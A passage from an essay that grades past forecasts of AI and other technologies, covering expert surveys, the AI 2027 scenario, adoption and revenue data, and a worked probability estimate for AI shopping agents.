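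The tournament's participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Hydrogen and carbon capture both require companies to build large plants, so the contrast with the AI forecasts resembles the one Kott and Perconti found between information technologies and heavy equipment.

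AI researchers also expected progress in mathematics to take longer than it did. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. The researchers expected solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, to take the longest, and gave it a 50% chance of being feasible within 27 years, or by about 2050.

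A year later, more than 1,000 researchers answered a similar survey. Their median date for such a problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The two figures may have been calculated differently, but researchers hadn't moved the date much closer.

AI solved its first Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the one about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium Problem.

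Whether a forecast about these problems has come true also depends on its wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts by a large group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute asked them whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Problem, which has plainly happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that human researchers still set the agenda. Although the mathematics is done, a strict reader could leave the Metaculus question open for some time.

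| What people were forecasting | Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold standard at the Olympiad | Tournament, 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (specialists) | July 2025 |
| AI can solve a famous open problem | Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | 50% by about 2050 | September 2026 |
| The same | Researcher survey, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 | September 2026 |
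| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Problem | Expert panel, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| AI solves one alone, with a published proof | Metaculus, mid-2026 | Median of December 2035 | Not yet on a strict reading |
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard maths test, at the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

Forecasts for the year ahead did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also very close on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems, slightly too high on a test of fixing software bugs, and 20 points too low on a computer security test. But half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group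 was far more bullish than most experts.

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, blamed his low forecasts partly on arithmetic. When AI is bad at a test, its score tends to grow by a constant factor. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months will expect 10% two years after the first score, while one who keeps doubling will expect 32%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, but people who expect it to stop sooner than it does will forecast too little progress.

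He had also assumed a rate between the slow progress before 2024 and the faster progress after it, but the faster trend continued. Discounting a trend isn't always a mistake. Weiser lowered a trend in processor speeds that looked too good to last, and his forecast was nearly right. In the 2022 tournament, though, individual forecasters on average failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

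Even forecasts for a few months ahead have been too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In April 2026 the best figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on its panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

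### Where forecasters were too early

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes how AI might take over programming and then AI research, and far surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later.

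In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, the same events would take 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months and end in mid-2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months and end in December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, which contradicts the scenario, where AI speeds up research.

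The scenario overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted that AI would fix 85% of the bugs in a standard test by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also correctly said that personal assistants that could order food would "struggle to get widespread usage". The forecasters graded themselves, as Nielsen did, but they published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet. Todd estimated that progress had run at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace and judged the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

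Loud public predictions did worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven predictions it followed, and only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for being loud can't show much about AI forecasts as a whole. Still, three of the four misses are about jobs, and the one about agents is a recent version of Maes's mistake.

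A larger set of forecasts is more reassuring. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by an investor, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true (48%) and 13 partly did, which raises the score to 57% if they get half credit. Kahn and Wiener got about the same share right in their 1967 forecasts, although they were looking 33 years ahead and the investor only one. The investor may be choosing harder questions.

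Revenue doesn't fit the pattern of forecasters expecting AI's abilities too late and its use too early. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of the year. It was $30.4 billion, almost twice their forecast, even though they were among the most bullish people in the world about AI. They did overestimate public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

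Grades can also go out of date within weeks. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard of a well-known AI forecast from 2024, found in June 2026 that revenue was well behind the forecast's rough figure of $100 billion a year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that amount combined, according to Todd. Whether the forecast now counts as correct on revenue depends on whether one adds different companies' revenues together.

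### How much people use AI

| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI | 25% | Census Bureau, reported December 2026 |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees who use it daily | 16% | Gallup, third quarter of 2026 |
| Companies that report any effect on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey, August 2026 |

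These figures come from different surveys and measure different things. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the Census Bureau's figure for businesses and adds that it is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. A share of businesses counts a shop with two workers and a bank with fifty thousand equally, so it can be much lower than the share of workers who use AI. Gallup surveyed employees instead, and its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of those who ever use AI at work use it every day.

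McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on profit, a share that hadn't grown. This counts against forecasts that AI would quickly change most companies' profits. But the share counts a company that saved a thousand dollars the same as one that saved a billion, so the total effect could have grown a lot even though the share did not.

The number of people who have tried AI is also a poor guide to how much work it does. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, according to Todd, while most forecasters had expected about 4%. The median expert on the panel expects it to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Use is growing from a low base and faster than most forecasters expected, but it would have to grow much faster still for AI to be doing most office work in 2027.

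Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence of speed. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Customers don't pay that much for something they never use. But quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the company added about $7 billion in the second quarter and about $5 billion in the third.

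Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit the quarter before, and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

The bigger risk is Anthropic's commitment to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter for another year, it would be less than three years of revenue at the new rate. Whether the commitment looks reckless or cautious therefore depends almost entirely on a growth forecast. Time Warner was in the same position with interactive television in 1994, though the amounts were about a hundred times smaller. But Anthropic already has customers, whereas Time Warner had to build a network before it could find out whether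 people would pay.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguished between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and how quickly people and organisations adopt the products. A new model can be released overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

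Narayanan and Kapoor took their main precedent from the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with a big electric motor gained little, because the building was still laid out around one source of power. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories around the flow of work and given machines their own motors. Weiser used the same history to show how motors vanish from people's attention. Narayanan and Kapoor were more interested in how long the change took, which is more useful to a forecaster.

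They also doubted that test results reveal much about jobs. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. And they warned against measuring AI use by the number of users. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The figures for 2026 mostly fit this account. AI has solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for over a century, but three-quarters of American businesses don't use it. The visions fit it too. Most of the parts for Maria's hotel room existed by 2010, but hotels didn't install them.

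However, slow diffusion doesn't mean that AI research will slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what happens outside the laboratory, so evidence that few companies profit from AI is little help in predicting how good the next model will be.

### The case that this time is faster

The main argument on the other side is that AI now speeds up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the gain was due to AI. It calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Better models help researchers build still better ones, so the gains may compound, whereas smart-home devices such as thermostats didn't help to design their successors.

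All the forecasters in that group now expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work, and expected this around 2050 if it happened.

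The panel's record on mathematics is a good reason not to rely on that date. But the group behind AI 2027 has changed its forecasts often. They moved later during 2025, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November post, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model. A forecaster who is that surprised should probably widen the range as well as move it. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

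Outsiders may find the speed-up hard to check. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers said what evidence would change their minds. They mentioned coding ability most often, and several pointed to METR's measure of task length. Two said companies might keep their best models to themselves to gain an advantage in research. If companies do that, public benchmarks will understate what AI can do.

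A second argument is that people need little new equipment. Weiser wanted hundreds of devices in each room, whereas a chatbot or an agent runs on a phone that most people already own. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, and that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The heavy equipment is in data centres, which companies have to build and find power for, so this part of the forecast deserves the same caution as forecasts about hydrogen plants.

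The third difference is money. EQUATOR, the British project on ubiquitous computing, had over £10 million for six years of work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day. Capital can pay for salespeople, for engineers who fit AI into a customer's systems, and for years of selling below cost. But it can't make people want to do more with a product, as Amazon found with its speakers, which people used mainly for songs and the weather.

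The two cases differ most on whether AI can do the slow work of adoption. If a company is slow because someone has to connect forty old databases, a good coding agent could shorten the job from years to weeks. An agent can do much less when a regulator has to approve a change or two departments are fighting over who controls it. Factory owners had both kinds of delay, and nobody knows how much of a typical company's delay in 2026 comes from each.

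The cases are also more compatible than they look. AI research could speed up enormously if a handful of companies used AI well, and those companies are the ones developing it, so they don't have to persuade households, hospitals or hotel chains to adopt it. The visions' poor record with consumers is therefore good evidence about consumer products but rather weak evidence about AI research.

### Adjusting a claim part by part

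It makes more sense to split a new forecast about AI into its claims about function, form, date and provider, and to check how past claims of each kind have done, than to shift the whole forecast. The record doesn't justify adding ten years to every forecast, for example, because that would have helped with Apple's butler but made the forecasts about mathematics even worse.

| Part | What the visions suggest | What AI forecasts suggest | Adjustment |
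|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Often right in the end | Test results came sooner than expected | Take it seriously, but settle what counts as doing the task |
| Form | Right for only 5 of the 25 claims about Sal and the European scenarios | Little evidence so far | Lower the estimate a lot if the claim names a new device |
| Date | Hardware trends near the mark, assistants over ten years late | Abilities too late, job effects often too early | Widen the range both ways, and treat ability and use separately |
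| Provider | AT&T became the main supplier of none of 17 services | Revenue higher than expected | Lower the estimate a lot if the claim names a company, and ask who pays |

A forecast of use needs more adjustment than a forecast of ability, because use depends on all four parts. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and readers who turn the answers into predictions about employment ignore that instruction.

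The dates in surveys also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap, which is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. They also found that people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance answered 17, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, though in mathematics that optimism would have made the forecasts more accurate.

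### A worked example: an agent that shops

A forecast that most American adults will let an AI agent make purchases by the end of 2028 would need a precise definition before anyone could grade it. Here, it counts as correct if more than half of adults in a national survey say that, within the past year, an agent chose what or where to buy for them and completed the payment. Telling a smart speaker to reorder the same coffee wouldn't count, because the owner has already made the choice.

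The claim names no device, so it needs no adjustment for form. The rest can be split into four stages, each with a probability that assumes the earlier stages have happened. These probabilities are illustrative, and other people could reasonably choose very different ones.

| Stage | Part | Probability, given the stages above |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, agents make a serious mistake in fewer than one ordinary purchase in a hundred | Function | 85% |
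| Most large shops and card companies accept purchases by agents | Provider | 80% |
| Most adults can get such an agent free or with something they already pay for | Provider | 85% |
| More than half of adults have let one buy something by the end of 2028 | Use and date | 25% |

Multiplying these gives

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.14

or about 14%. The first figure is high because agents already make purchases and have been improving quickly. The second is lower because a shop may not want a competitor's software between it and its customers, and somebody has to pay when an agent orders the wrong sofa. One sign to watch for is in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for agents' purchases. The third allows for the cost of computing, which kept OpenAI's Dots on an expensive plan at first.

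The last stage matters most, and ChatGPT's adoption is a useful precedent for it. Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, about 27 months after its release. OpenAI and Meta launched their personal agents in September 2026, about 27 months before the end of 2028. If agents spread as fast as ChatGPT did, they would still be well short of half of adults by then, and they may spread more slowly, because trying a chatbot takes no bank card and very little trust. However, companies can now add an agent to apps that hundreds of millions of people already use, which is why the figure is 25% rather than 5%.

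The estimate for the last stage affects the result more than any other number. An estimate of 10% gives a result of about 6%, and an estimate of 50% gives about 29%. Most of the time spent on the forecast should therefore go into this estimate.

Extra details make a claim much less likely. Adding that OpenAI would be the main supplier, if this had a 30% chance, would lower the result to about 4%. Adding that people would mostly shop through a new device such as a pair of glasses, at 5%, would lower it to below 1%. Allowing more time raises the probability. With a deadline of 2033, one might put the stages at 97%, 93%, 95% and 65%, which gives 56%. So the same person could consistently think that the claim is probably true for 2033 and probably false for 2028.

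### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the stage probabilities leaves out other routes to the same result. In this example, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the first three stages fails, but people might still shop with agents that make more mistakes or cost a little more. If the claim has a 4% chance of coming true despite such a failure, that adds 0.42 × 0.04, or just under two percentage points, and brings the total to 16%. The correction is small here but grows if the list contains a stage that isn't necessary.

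A worse problem is that stages tend to succeed or fail together. Take five stages, each with a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Now suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI improves quickly and each stage has a 95% chance, while in the other it disappoints and each has a 45% chance. Each stage still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

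0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ = 0.40

which is more than twice as high. Conditional probabilities are supposed to take care of this, since each later number should rise once the earlier stages have gone well. In practice it is easy to write down the number one would have given anyway.

Multiplying probabilities over a long list of stages makes the underestimate worse. Splitting a claim into twelve stages and giving each a generous 90% produces a forecast of 28%. In 2024 somebody could have listed the obstacles between AI and a Millennium Problem, such as having new ideas, keeping a very long argument straight and checking it. But the same improvements in the models helped with several of these obstacles at once, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would have given too low a figure. Todd thought the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new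 insights might be larger than it turned out to be, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027.

Forecasters can check a claim by estimating its probability directly from similar products before multiplying the probabilities of its stages. If the spread of ChatGPT and smartphones suggests 25% and the stages give 14%, one of the two is off, and looking for a stage whose probability is too low will often show which. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by writing a whole scenario and then measuring how fast events moved through it. But a vivid scenario can lead readers to make the opposite error and forget how many things have to happen for it to come true.

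### How much weight can nine visions bear?

We can use the nine visions to judge the direction of the adjustments above, but not their size. Three of the nine clearly overrated what machines would do by themselves. Even if the nine were a random sample of all published visions, the true share that made this mistake could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 65%. But these are famous visions that influenced each other, so the real uncertainty is wider.

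The AI forecasts are a selected sample too. Most of the settled ones cover a single period of very fast progress, from 2022 to 2026, and many depend on the same language models. If progress had stalled in 2024, the superforecasters would look more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks by 2100, so a good record on benchmarks isn't yet a reason to trust someone's forecasts for the rest of the century.

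The next large group of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
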